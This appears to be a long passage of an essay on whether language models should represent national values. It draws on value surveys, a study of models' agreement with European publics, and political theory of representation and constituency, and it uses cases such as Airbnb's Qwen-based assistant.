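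Now suppose a developer in A replaces a foreign model that always answers 55 with a national one that always answers 45. People in A differed from the foreign model's answer by 14.5 points on average, and they differ from the national model's by 12. The national model matches A's average exactly, but it reduces the average disagreement by only about a sixth.

Real countries can overlap even more. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, developed a measure of how many answers two groups have in common. In one comparison, about 86% of British participants' responses had a counterpart among Polish ones, according to Science Trends' *People from different countries, age groups and with different formal education level*. The same research found larger differences between countries than between age groups or education levels, but even the countries had most of their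 answers in common, so it gives some support to both sides.

### Which values, and when?

The size of national differences also depends on what researchers ask. Fischer and Schwartz mainly studied broad values such as benevolence, while many tests of language models use questions about specific acts. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared 76 countries' average answers to 40 WVS questions asked in every round since 1981. National averages moved apart on 27 of them. The standard deviation of these averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

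Much of the change was a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. In each country's first WVS survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. National averages diverged most on seven questions, including those on obedience, divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Researchers who test models on these subjects might therefore find smaller national differences on others.

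National values also change. On a scale from 0 to 1, Australians' average rating of how justifiable divorce is rose from 0.45 to 0.74. A model that represented the Australians of the early 1980s would be a poor match for Australians now, so a government that wants a model to represent the nation's values has to decide how often to update the model. It might also consider representing a region instead of a nation, because Jackson and Medvedev found that countries in the same region had become more alike in their values.

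People can also share a value and disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered. Participants in different countries tended to give different examples. In a second study, with 677 people, participants could usually tell which value an example from another country illustrated, so they understood the value in much the same way even though they associated it with different behaviour.

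Hanel and colleagues, for example, cite research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did, but supported gender equality less. In most of the other European countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. A model that endorses equality in general terms could therefore suit the Turkish and Swedish publics equally well, but not once it answers a specific question such as whether a husband should have the final say. The Swiss charter's principles may also have won such wide agreement because they were general.

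### Does the question mean the same thing everywhere?

All these comparisons assume that a survey measures the same attitude in every country. Researchers call this property measurement invariance. To test it, they usually assume that each answer depends partly on an underlying attitude that they can't observe directly:

x = τ + λη + e

Here x is a person's answer, η is the underlying attitude (say, tolerance), λ is how strongly the answer responds to that attitude, τ is the answer's starting level, and e is everything else. Researchers need several questions about the same attitude to estimate these quantities.

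Researchers then check three increasingly strict conditions. Configural invariance means the same questions belong together in every country. Metric invariance means λ is also the same, so a given rise in tolerance changes the answers equally everywhere. Scalar invariance means τ is the same too, which researchers need to compare national averages.

Suppose people in two countries are equally tolerant, with an average η of 5 and a λ of 1 in both. But τ is 0 in the first country and −2 in the second, because divorce is illegal there and some respondents take "justifiable" to mean "permitted". The average answers will be 5 and 3. A model that answers 5 will seem to share the first country's values but not the second's, even though the two publics are equally tolerant.

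The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the WVS for this problem in 2016. According to Wightman and colleagues, they found that the survey's value scales lack the configural and metric invariance needed for meaningful comparison, except among advanced post-industrial democracies. Seminar slides from the Russian research laboratory LCSR (2015) report that Alemán and Woods found poor fit and non-invariance both in the pair of scales that run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression, and in a later index of "emancipative" values.

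The Economist placed 25 language models on much the same two scales. If Alemán and Woods are right, comparing a model with Sweden or Canada on such a map is reasonable, but its distance from Egypt or Pakistan may partly reflect how people there understand the questions. Using single questions instead of scales leaves the problem in place and makes it harder to detect, because one question can't show whether a low average comes from η or from τ.

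The problem also affects Akaliyski and colleagues' defence of national culture, which relies on the WVS. If people in a country share an unusual understanding of a question, their towns will cluster together whether or not they share an unusual value. But poor invariance doesn't show that nations are alike. Two publics that understand "obedience" differently may well have different cultures, but the survey can't measure how much they differ.

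### Ten models and 30 publics

Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University compared how closely language models agree with European Social Survey respondents from different countries and social groups. They tested nine models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. The paper lists ten entries because it includes Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

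The subjects of the 47 survey questions included trust, gay rights, gender equality, climate change and European integration. Twenty-one of the questions were short portraits based on Schwartz's theory of values, like those in Segerer's test. One, for example, described a person who thinks it is important to be rich. The researchers asked the models all the questions in English, without giving them a persona.

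For each group, they calculated how far its agreement with a model was above or below the model's overall average, then averaged these gaps across the ten entries. Their score falls as a person's answer gets further from the model's, so the gaps can be converted into steps on a five-point question.

| Groups compared | Gap in agreement | Steps on a five-point question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 |
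| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |

In each row, the models agreed more with the group named first. Among countries, they agreed most with people in Sweden and least with people in Bulgaria, and that gap was larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single social characteristic. The models generally agreed most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries.

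That comparison somewhat favours countries, because the two most extreme of 30 countries are likely to be further apart than the two most extreme of a handful of income or religious groups. Taras and colleagues made the same point about their own data, where country had many more categories than the other groupings.

Agreement also rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. It was higher for people with larger incomes, white-collar jobs and financially secure childhoods. Non-religious people agreed with the models more than religious people did, and Muslims had the lowest agreement of any social group. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gay rights and gender equality may explain much of the religious gap, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

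Some results don't fit the idea that the models simply represent urban professionals. People living on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models more than city dwellers did. People who spend the most time online also agreed more than average, perhaps because they wrote more of the training text, but so did those who spend the least.

### Country or social position?

Bulgaria is poorer than Sweden and has far more Orthodox Christians, so the gap between them might only reflect differences in their social make-up. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same make-up. They estimated how likely someone with a given education, income, religion and so on was to live in each country, then weighted each respondent by 1 divided by the probability for their own country. This gives more weight to people who are unusual for their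 country. A Bulgarian with a 50% estimated chance of living in Bulgaria would count twice, and one with a 5% chance would count 20 times.

The differences between countries hardly shrank after the reweighting. The standard deviation of the countries' average agreement fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mistral Large had the largest proportional fall, at about 15%. A Swede and a Bulgarian with similar social characteristics would still tend to differ in how far they agree with a model. But the reweighting evened out religious denomination least well, so religion may account for some of the remaining gap.

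Wightman and colleagues also tested how well country and 15 social characteristics, including age, sex, education, income, job and religion, predict each person's agreement with a model. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15–22% for the other models. It explained about as much as all 15 social characteristics together, or more. Country and social characteristics combined explained at most 42.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7, so more than half of the variance was left unexplained for every model.

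These percentages are higher than the 2–12% from Fischer and Schwartz, but they measure something else. They concern how closely people agree with a model, averaged over dozens of questions, which removes some of the randomness in individual answers. Many of the questions also cover public controversies, and Wightman and colleagues think these questions may mainly capture a country's political climate and media.

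With only the 21 Schwartz portraits, country explained much less of the variance than before for most models (the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5), and less relative to the social characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as country still explained far more than the social characteristics. The general pattern fits what Fischer and Schwartz found among people: national differences are small for abstract values and larger on questions about gay couples adopting children or the future of the European Union.

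The case for comparing these countries is weaker than Wightman and colleagues suggest. They argue that earlier work on invariance makes the answers comparable enough across their sample. But Alemán and Woods supported such comparisons only among advanced post-industrial democracies, which may not include Ukraine, Montenegro or Bulgaria. The earlier studies of the Schwartz portraits in the European Social Survey found metric invariance, which is not enough for comparing averages. Some, though probably not all, of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria could therefore come from differences in how people understand the questions.

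The study gives little evidence that a model is closest to its maker's country. Wightman and colleagues found broadly similar patterns across models and commented on individual models only when they behaved unusually. They do not report that Mistral's models were unusually close to French respondents. Mistral's models also differed a good deal from each other, with Mistral Medium 3.5 scoring about 0.58 for overall agreement and Mistral Large scoring 0.708. The models matched the Swedish public best, although none of the four companies is Swedish.

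### What one answer can represent

A developer who wants a model's default answer to represent a nation has to choose how to summarize its people's views. The average is the easiest summary to calculate, and it works well if most people's views are close to it. In a divided country, however, the average may be an opinion that hardly anyone holds.

Some people do hold the majority's answer to any one question, but a model answers many questions, and people in the majority on one are often in the minority on another. Suppose 60% of a country takes the majority side on each of ten questions, and a person's answers to some questions don't predict their answers to the others. Only about 0.6% of people (0.6¹⁰) would then be on the majority side every time. Real opinions are correlated to some extent, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, a model that always gave the majority answer would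 express a combination of views that few of its users shared. Wightman and colleagues also warn that reducing a country to its majority profile disregards minority perspectives.

A model can represent a range of opinion by describing it. If a user asks what Bulgarians think about gay couples adopting, the most accurate answer gives the main positions and roughly how many people hold each. This works less well when the user wants help with a decision. A mother who asks how to respond to her son's coming out needs advice, and advice depends on some view of what would be good for them both. A model could offer two or three approaches, but its developer would still have influenced which ones it mentioned and which came first.

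Without any such choice, current models seem to come closest to the views of a social class. Wightman and colleagues found that letting the effect of education, income or religion vary by country improved their predictions only moderately, so the same kinds of people seem to agree with the models across most of Europe. In both Bulgaria and Sweden, they tend to be richer, more educated and less religious. If a Bulgarian company built a model that was closer to the national average but kept this tendency, educated and well-off Bulgarians would still agree with it more than poorer and more religious Bulgarians would.

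## Who is a model's constituency?

Whether it is a fault for models to agree most with one social class depends on whom they are supposed to represent, and no survey can settle that. Political theorists have long argued about whom elected politicians are supposed to represent. They use the word "constituency" for the people a representative is supposed to represent and answer to.

### What it takes to represent somebody

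Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, distinguished several meanings of "represent". A jury represents a town by roughly resembling it, a flag represents a country by standing for it, and a lawyer represents a client by acting for her. The flag and the lawyer don't need to resemble what they represent. Pitkin also discussed how a representative gets the position (authorisation) and how people can later punish or remove them (accountability). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out that these formal arrangements alone provide no standard for judging how well a representative does the job.

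Pitkin thought that political representation mainly meant "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Most research on models' values instead measures how closely those values resemble people's. A model's weights also don't change when somebody complains, so only the company or government behind it can respond.

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objected that Pitkin assumed everybody already knew who the represented people were and what they wanted. He treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others may reject. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object. The object is a picture of some real people or thing, called the referent, and always leaves something out. When India's science minister promised AI that would reflect the experiences of 1.4 billion Indians, he was the maker and BharatGen was the subject. The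 object was his picture of a people with shared values, the referent was the actual population, and the audience included voters and possible buyers.

Saward's scheme allows for claims of the form "it represents", where the maker of the claim differs from its subject, the thing said to represent others. This suits language models, since the minister or executive who claims that a model represents a country is the person to question about it. Members of the audience can challenge the maker by asking, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?"

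Users can't object to a model's origin or approve of it if they don't know what they are using. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Until then, most of Cursor's users didn't know that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

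Saward writes in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people gains some democratic legitimacy when an "appropriate constituency" accepts it under certain conditions. Applause at a launch event wouldn't count for much, and somebody still has to work out which constituency is the appropriate one.

Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, distinguished the people eligible to vote for a representative from the people whose interests the representative looks after. In his 2005 book *The Concept of Constituency*, he used "constituency" only for the first group. In that strict sense, no language model has a constituency, because nobody elects language models.

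Rehfeld proposed that large countries assign voters to electoral districts at random, for life, so that each district looks like the whole nation. The voters in such a district would have nothing special in common, but they could still vote their representative out. A constituency therefore doesn't need shared values. A government that can't find any distinctively Swiss or Indian values could still build a model that is accountable to the Swiss or to Indians.

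*Two Concepts of Constituency* (2015) criticises Rehfeld for confusing a list of people, such as an electoral roll, with a group that forms when candidates and voters talk to each other and organise. A developer can easily define the list, for example by deciding that a model is for everybody in Norway, but this doesn't give Norwegians a spokesperson or a way to complain.

### Who decides who decides?

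Before people can vote on who belongs to the constituency, somebody has to choose the voters. If a second vote chooses them, somebody has to choose the voters for that one, and so on without end (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson 2021). Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes about boundaries (quoted in Arrhenius 2004, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*).

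Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum there, or in the whole United Kingdom, could confirm that it belongs to the UK. An Irish nationalist would object that the decision about who could vote had fixed the result in advance. The nationalist could be just as committed a democrat as the unionist who accepted the result.

*On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues that a shared culture can't determine who belongs to a nation, because a culture has no fixed boundary before politics gives it one. If that is right, people who want a model to express a nation's values can't define the nation as everyone who shares its culture. Catalans and other Spaniards, for example, disagree about whether Catalans are a separate nation, so a developer who builds a model for "the Spanish people" has to take a side.

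Existing borders define a constituency more clearly, but not always fairly. Arrhenius imagines an American referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test in Nevada would land on Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test beside the Mexican border into Mexico. Americans choose the border site in a vote that excludes Mexicans. Arrhenius prefers the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects in a relevant way should have some influence over it.

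This principle gives a say to people who never use a model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A bank customer in Busan may never have used DeepSeek, but the company's decision to let anyone download its models could matter more to her than to most of its users.

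The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a company is deciding whether to offer its chatbot in Swahili. If it does, the chatbot's answers will affect millions of Swahili speakers. If it doesn't, their lives go on as before, so one could argue that the decision didn't affect them and they had no right to a say. The company could then exclude them from the decision just by choosing not to offer Swahili. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But almost any decision could lead to almost anything, so nearly everyone in the world would get a say on nearly everything.

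*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, which was its original purpose. It adds that if people get a say because of their interests, it isn't obvious why those with a lot at stake should have the same say as those with very little. *Defining the demos* rejects the principle altogether and would let any group run its own affairs as long as it doesn't harm outsiders. Under this rule, the Swiss could build whatever model they liked for themselves, but they couldn't release one that helped criminals rob Korean banks.

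Angell and Huseby (2020) ask in *The All Affected Principle* whether the principle applies to firms. This matters for language models because firms make most of the decisions about them.

Whelan objected that the principle would need a different set of voters for every decision. Arrhenius replies that it can still serve as an ideal, even if nobody can follow it as a procedure. A utilitarian who can't calculate the consequences of every act can still use the utilitarian ideal to choose between rules of thumb. This seems right, but while the ideal gives a developer a way to criticise a consultation afterwards, it doesn't provide a list of people to invite, because no register of "everyone affected" exists and nobody could compile one.

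### Citizens, residents and the state

Citizens of a model's country of origin are much easier to identify, because governments issue passports and keep registers. In a democracy, they also elect the government that regulates the developer, and they can vote it out if it spends public money on a bad model. But they may have little connection with the model. If they are the constituency, then the constituency of Humain's Arabic-language model, which China's MiniMax built, is Chinese citizens, most of whom can't read Arabic.

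Researchers who measure national values usually survey residents, whatever their citizenship, and the Apertus team did the same for its charter. It makes sense to include non-citizens because a Portuguese nurse in Geneva, for example, lives under Swiss law and may have to use a Swiss model at work. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are not Swiss citizens.

Qatar is a harder case because close to nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, many of them from South Asia. If residents are the constituency, a model meant to reflect Qatar's cultural identity would mainly represent people from other countries. Foreign residents may well deserve a say in a system that officials use on them, but they probably aren't the people whose identity the Qatari government has in mind. Permits and censuses identify most residents but miss people who avoid officials because they have no right to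 stay.

The state is the easiest candidate for a model's constituency to identify, apart from disputed cases such as Taiwan. It can also sign a contract or take a developer to court, which a population can hardly do without a state. Some developers answer to a state. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argued that China's system strips firms like Alibaba of "any practical ability to resist state demands".

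If the committees are right, this shows who can give Alibaba orders, but not whom its models ought to serve. A state may have a stronger or weaker claim to represent a constituency, but it isn't the constituency itself. The Chinese state, for example, claims to act for all its citizens, including Uyghurs, but a model that denied the detention of Uyghurs would serve the state against them.

### Users, customers and speakers

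Users receive a model's answers and may act on them, so they have a more direct claim to be its constituency than citizens who never use it. But a company influences who its users are through the countries, languages and prices it chooses, so treating users as the constituency would give the company a say in whom its model represents. A model also affects many people who don't use it, such as job applicants when an employer has it sort their applications.

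Arrhenius suggests that a person has some influence over a choice between A and B if there is a possible combination of everyone's preferences in which A wins if and only if she prefers A. A chatbot's thumbs-up button passes this test only if there is some pattern of ratings in which her rating would decide whether the company changes the model. Users can't check whether there is.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can at least count its accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, often can't tell who is using it. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that 39% of the adapted models created on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen. Each of these models can have its own users, and nobody keeps a list of those users.

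Customers can withhold their money, which gives them leverage that other people lack, but this leverage can take time to use. IANS reports that DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told House investigators it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, although it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Billing records identify customers precisely, but one bank may spend more than thousands of individual subscribers. A constituency of customers would therefore resemble a shareholders' meeting more than a nation, because influence would depend on spending.

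People can buy a product without approving of its values. Rehfeld makes a similar point about governments. He argues that public approval alone can't make a government legitimate, since people might approve only because somebody has tricked them. He thinks they also need to know which institutions govern them and be able to find out why. Cursor's customers didn't endorse whatever outlook Composer 2 may have inherited from Moonshot if they had never heard that Moonshot was involved.

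A model's constituency could be the speakers of a language, because the same model can answer differently in different languages. Everyone who uses Thai has a stake in how a model handles Thai. This constituency can cross borders. Singapore's government developed a model called SEA-LION, which Yew and colleagues say has a reputation for handling Indonesian languages better than leading companies' models. Indonesians may benefit from it more than Singaporeans, but they can't vote in Singapore's elections.

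A constituency defined by language can also group people who want nothing to do with each other. Many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian, and in a constituency of Russian speakers they would be a small minority among citizens of the country that invaded theirs. Censuses often record people's mother tongue, but most English speakers learned English as a second language, so these records don't settle who counts as an English speaker.

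### The people who wrote and rated the text

The people who wrote the training text can say that the model wouldn't exist without them and that hardly anyone asked their permission. They have a good case for payment or for a right to refuse, but it is much less clear that a model should represent them. If each document in the Chinese dataset that Waight and colleagues searched counted equally, the officials behind the state's text would have far more say than Wikipedia's volunteers. Counting each writer once would be fairer but impossible, because many writers are anonymous or dead and most developers don't publish their data.

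Annotators are fewer, and they can be identified from payroll records. They may deserve a say for the same reason other workers do, and their judgements affect a model far more directly than a forum post does. But it would be odd to conclude that OpenAI's early models should have represented the Philippines and Bangladesh because many of its contractors came from there. Annotators apply a company's instructions much as polling clerks apply electoral law, and the winner of an election owes the clerks no special loyalty for helping to produce the result.

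### A Chinese model, an American company and a host in Lisbon

These principles diverge in the case of Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS. Airbnb told the House committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese companies had no access to Airbnb's data.

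Suppose a Brazilian woman living in Lisbon rents out a room through Airbnb. A guest from Norway cancels the night before he is due, because his father is in hospital. She asks the assistant, in Portuguese, whether it would be fair to keep his money. Airbnb's rules may allow it, but she wants to know what a decent person would do.

| Principle | Constituency in this case |
|---|---|
| Citizens of the country of origin | Chinese citizens, or American citizens if Airbnb's changes make it the developer |
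| Residents of the country where people use the model | Everyone living in Portugal, including the host |
| The state | China, which has power over Alibaba; the United States, which has power over Airbnb; or Portugal |
| Users | Hosts and guests in any country who write to the assistant |
| Customers | Nobody at Airbnb, if this means Alibaba's customers; hosts and guests, if it means Airbnb's |
| Speakers of the language | Portuguese speakers, most of whom live in Brazil |
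| Authors of the training text | Mostly unknown people, many of them writing in English or Chinese |
| Annotators | Whoever rated answers for Alibaba, and for Airbnb if it used annotators too |
| Everyone affected | The host and the guest, perhaps his family, and others who would face the same advice |

The host isn't a citizen of China, the United States or Portugal, so defining the constituency as the citizens of any one of these countries leaves her out. Defining it as Portuguese speakers includes her, but a large majority of them are Brazilian. That might suit her, but it would surprise her neighbours in Lisbon. The guest has the most to lose from this answer, but he took no part in the conversation and may not speak Portuguese.

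Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, focus more on who made the model. In the foreword to their committees' November report, they argue that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

This is partly right about the assistant in Lisbon. Alibaba decided what Qwen learned first, and customising a model doesn't necessarily remove the effects. But Alibaba can't change the copy on Airbnb's servers. If the assistant is too hard on guests with sick parents, Airbnb can give it new instructions.

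The committees' own findings also suggest that the influence on Chinese models may be partly American. The committees say that major Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and a model can acquire another's skills without its values. Still, some of the people who rated answers for Chinese models may have worked for American firms.

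Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Garbarino and Moolenaar want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These proposals wouldn't obviously stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service. If Congress went further and stopped it, the host in Lisbon would get a different assistant because of a decision by politicians she can't vote for. Americans would have a legitimate interest in their security, and she would still have an interest in the advice she receives.

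It may help to ask who should have a say in each decision, instead of looking for one constituency for the whole model. Whelan was right that this produces a new constituency for each decision, but there are only a few major decisions about a model. Alibaba's choice of training text could affect everyone who uses any of the many models derived from Qwen, and Alibaba can't consult them all. Airbnb's instructions about refunds mainly affect its hosts and guests, whom it can reach by email.

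### Peoples without a national model

Talk of national models can obscure the fact that countries and peoples don't always match. Tens of millions of Kurds, for example, live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria and have no state of their own. Even if all four governments built models that perfectly matched their national averages, Kurds would be a minority of the people represented in each average.

Minorities within one state face a similar problem and must choose between two imperfect remedies. They can ask for their own model, which may be small and poor, or for influence over the national one, where the majority can outvote them. Minority voters face much the same choice when officials draw electoral districts. A district of their own can guarantee them one representative, while being spread over several districts may give them some influence over several representatives.

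A claim to represent a whole nation can hide such groups. BharatGen covers 22 languages, as many as India's constitution lists. If they are the same languages, they don't include Bhili, which about ten million people named as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. Saward warns that claims like the minister's can silence the people they describe, by appearing to speak for them already. But he also says that being named in a claim gives people a basis for disputing it. Bhili speakers can reply that they are among the 1.4 billion Indians whose languages the minister promised to reflect.

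Diasporas complicate the question because they may outnumber the people at home. More people of Armenian descent live outside Armenia than in it, and many of their families speak Western Armenian, which differs from the country's official standard. They may care a great deal about how an Armenian model describes the genocide of 1915, but they have a weaker claim to decide how it discusses a peace treaty with Azerbaijan, since they wouldn't live with the consequences. It is also hard to say who belongs to a diaspora, because descent has no natural cut-off and an emigrant's great-granddaughter in Los Angeles may or may not think of herself as Armenian.

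Indigenous nations in Canada have set out their claims more precisely, in principles that cover ownership, control, access and possession of their data. Yew and colleagues describe these principles as a refusal to cede Indigenous knowledge to the federal government or to companies. Because the principles concern authority over data, a Canadian model trained on Cree stories without permission could violate them even if it described Cree life accurately.

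Many First Nations keep membership lists, so they are easier to consult than "users anywhere". But even in their case, the state they are asserting their rights against has helped define who belongs. Canadian law has long determined who has official Indian status, and for generations it took that status away from many women who married men without it.

### Could a model represent nobody?

A sceptic might reject the question and say that a language model represents nobody. On this view, a model is a product that people may use or ignore, like a hammer or a novel, and a Norwegian novelist doesn't need Norway's permission to publish.

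*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for someone, which involves two parties (a lawyer represents a client), from portraying something, which has three parts (a novel represents Norway as a lonely place). This helps the sceptic, because a novelist can portray a people without acting for them, and a model that describes what Bulgarians think is also producing a portrait. Bulgarians can complain that the portrait is false, but an accurate one doesn't need their authorisation.

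Some models act for somebody, but rarely for a nation. Airbnb's assistant acts for Airbnb, as a call-centre worker would. If a worker in Manila explained the refund policy to a host in Lisbon, nobody would ask whether he represented Filipino or Portuguese values. The sceptic is right that a product like this doesn't need a national constituency.

The argument doesn't work for a model that a government presents as the nation's own. Saward observes that even maps and paintings represent something only because somebody presents them that way. When a minister says that a model carries the nation's values, he makes a claim about real people, and they can ask what entitles him to make it. Books can raise a similar question. If a government requires every school to use the same history book, parents may reasonably want to know who chose it. A minister could avoid much of the difficulty by promising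 only, say, a cheap model that writes good Hindi.

Even a tool that represents nobody can affect people who deserve a say. Villagers who live below a planned dam, for example, have a strong claim to be heard before anyone builds it, because they could drown if it fails. Customers of the South Korean banks could make the same kind of claim about how developers release models that can help hackers.

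## Should a model follow national opinion, and who would decide?

Even if a country had settled who should have a say over its model, its people would still have to decide whether they wanted the model to share their opinions. In a fair vote, they might choose a chatbot that stays out of arguments about divorce. A company could also build a model that matched every poll without consulting anyone.

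### Reasons to follow national opinion

The most principled argument for following national opinion is self-determination. Countries already decide what schools teach about sex and what public broadcasters may show. A chatbot that millions of people consult about marriage and child-rearing could come to matter as much, and it is hard to see why a company in California should decide how it answers in Norway. But this argument supports letting Norwegians choose, and they could choose a foreign model or ask for one whose answers most of them disagree with.

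Advice also has to fit local institutions. Suggesting a care home for an elderly father is little use where care homes are scarce, and a divorced woman's prospects depend on the courts, the benefits system and whether her relatives will still speak to her. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum. To give such advice, a model needs to know what people around the user think and do, but it doesn't need to share their views. A lawyer, for example, can warn a client that her family will condemn her divorce without the lawyer condemning it.

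People who care little about public opinion in their own country may still dislike one foreign company's outlook spreading everywhere. If every country used the same default and it was wrong about something, people would have fewer alternatives to compare it with. National defaults would preserve differences between countries, but within each country they would only replace one default with another, and a secular Egyptian might prefer the foreign one.

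### Reasons not to follow it

A majority can be mistaken. Whether a beating harms a child, for example, doesn't depend on how many people think it does. As Australians grew more accepting of divorce, a model that followed their opinion would have changed its advice to a woman in the same unhappy marriage, even though no one had learned anything new about it. On some questions, though, common opinion helps make an answer right. If nearly everyone in a country takes offence when a guest refuses food, refusing it is rude there.

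Majorities can also treat minorities unjustly. Democracies use constitutions and courts to limit what 60% of voters can do to the other 40%. A model that adopts the majority's view has no such limit, and it would present that view to members of the minority in private, often when they had asked for help.

Governments can present their own views as the people's. OpenAI has been working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who worked on the project as saying that the UAE hopes this version will follow the monarchy's political line. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. Emiratis can't vote the monarchy out, so its line is poor evidence of what they think. OpenAI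 plans to keep offering its global version in the country, so residents would at least have an alternative.

People who ask for advice also tend to want more than the average of their neighbours' opinions. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband, for example, probably already knows what her neighbours think.

### Two test cases

The World Values Survey's subjects include homosexuality and parents beating their children. On both, the people with the most to lose are usually not in the majority.

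A 17-year-old boy in a country where most people think homosexuality is never justifiable might tell a chatbot that he thinks he is gay and ask whether something is wrong with him. A model that followed national opinion would answer yes. Self-determination does little to justify that answer, because his feelings are much less the majority's business than the school curriculum is, and he is one of the people too.

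Fitting the answer to the country matters more in his case. If sex between men is a crime there, cheerful advice to come out at school could get him arrested or beaten. He needs advice that takes account of the law and how his neighbours are likely to react, and a model can give it without condemning him. His government might object that a reassuring answer is a foreign default, and it may be, but where an answer comes from doesn't show whether it is right.

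Sometimes the law is an obstacle to helping the boy. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell users who ask about gay rights that their request breaks the law. OpenAI would be open about the restriction, and a company that ignored the law might have to leave the country. But the boy would still get no help, and the notice might frighten him.

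A mother might ask a model whether to smack her six-year-old for stealing. The child has the most at stake but takes no part in the conversation. Children don't influence the national average either, because the survey interviews only adults, so even a unanimous result would leave out their views.

Western countries also disagree with one another. Sweden banned smacking in 1979, while parents may legally do it in every American state. A model should tell a mother in Stockholm, but not one in Texas, that smacking is illegal. But the evidence on how smacking affects children is the same in both places. Much of it links smacking to more aggression later, though researchers find it hard to separate cause and effect.

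The case against following majorities applies as much to conservatives who are in the minority as it does to the boy. A Pentecostal father in Sweden might want help explaining his church's teaching on marriage to his daughter, and a model that followed Swedish opinion might lecture him instead.

### Fair principles, open conflict and human rights

If neither majorities nor companies should decide these questions alone, people need another way to choose a model's principles. The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested one in 2020, which is summarised in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). He thought developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, using a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find "the true moral theory" and program it into machines. People may accept a result they didn't prefer if the process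 was fair.

Gabriel discussed three ways to find such principles. People with different moral outlooks may already share some values, perhaps including basic human rights. They could also ask what rules they would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Or they could combine their preferences, for example by voting.

The second of these helps with the boy's case. Someone who didn't know whether he would be the boy or the boy's devout father would probably reject a model that humiliated either of them. That person might also want the model to warn the boy about real dangers, but could still be unsure how it should answer the boy's question. If the model declined to answer, the boy might well take that as a yes.

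The political theorist Chantal Mouffe would doubt that any principles could be neutral here. She thinks that every consensus excludes somebody, and that calling it neutral hides the exclusion. Buyl and colleagues cite her to explain why they did not rank models from neutral to biased. Mouffe prefers "agonistic pluralism", in which people with opposing outlooks compete openly and treat each other as legitimate opponents instead of enemies. Applied to language models, this favours having several models with declared outlooks over one that is supposed to have none.

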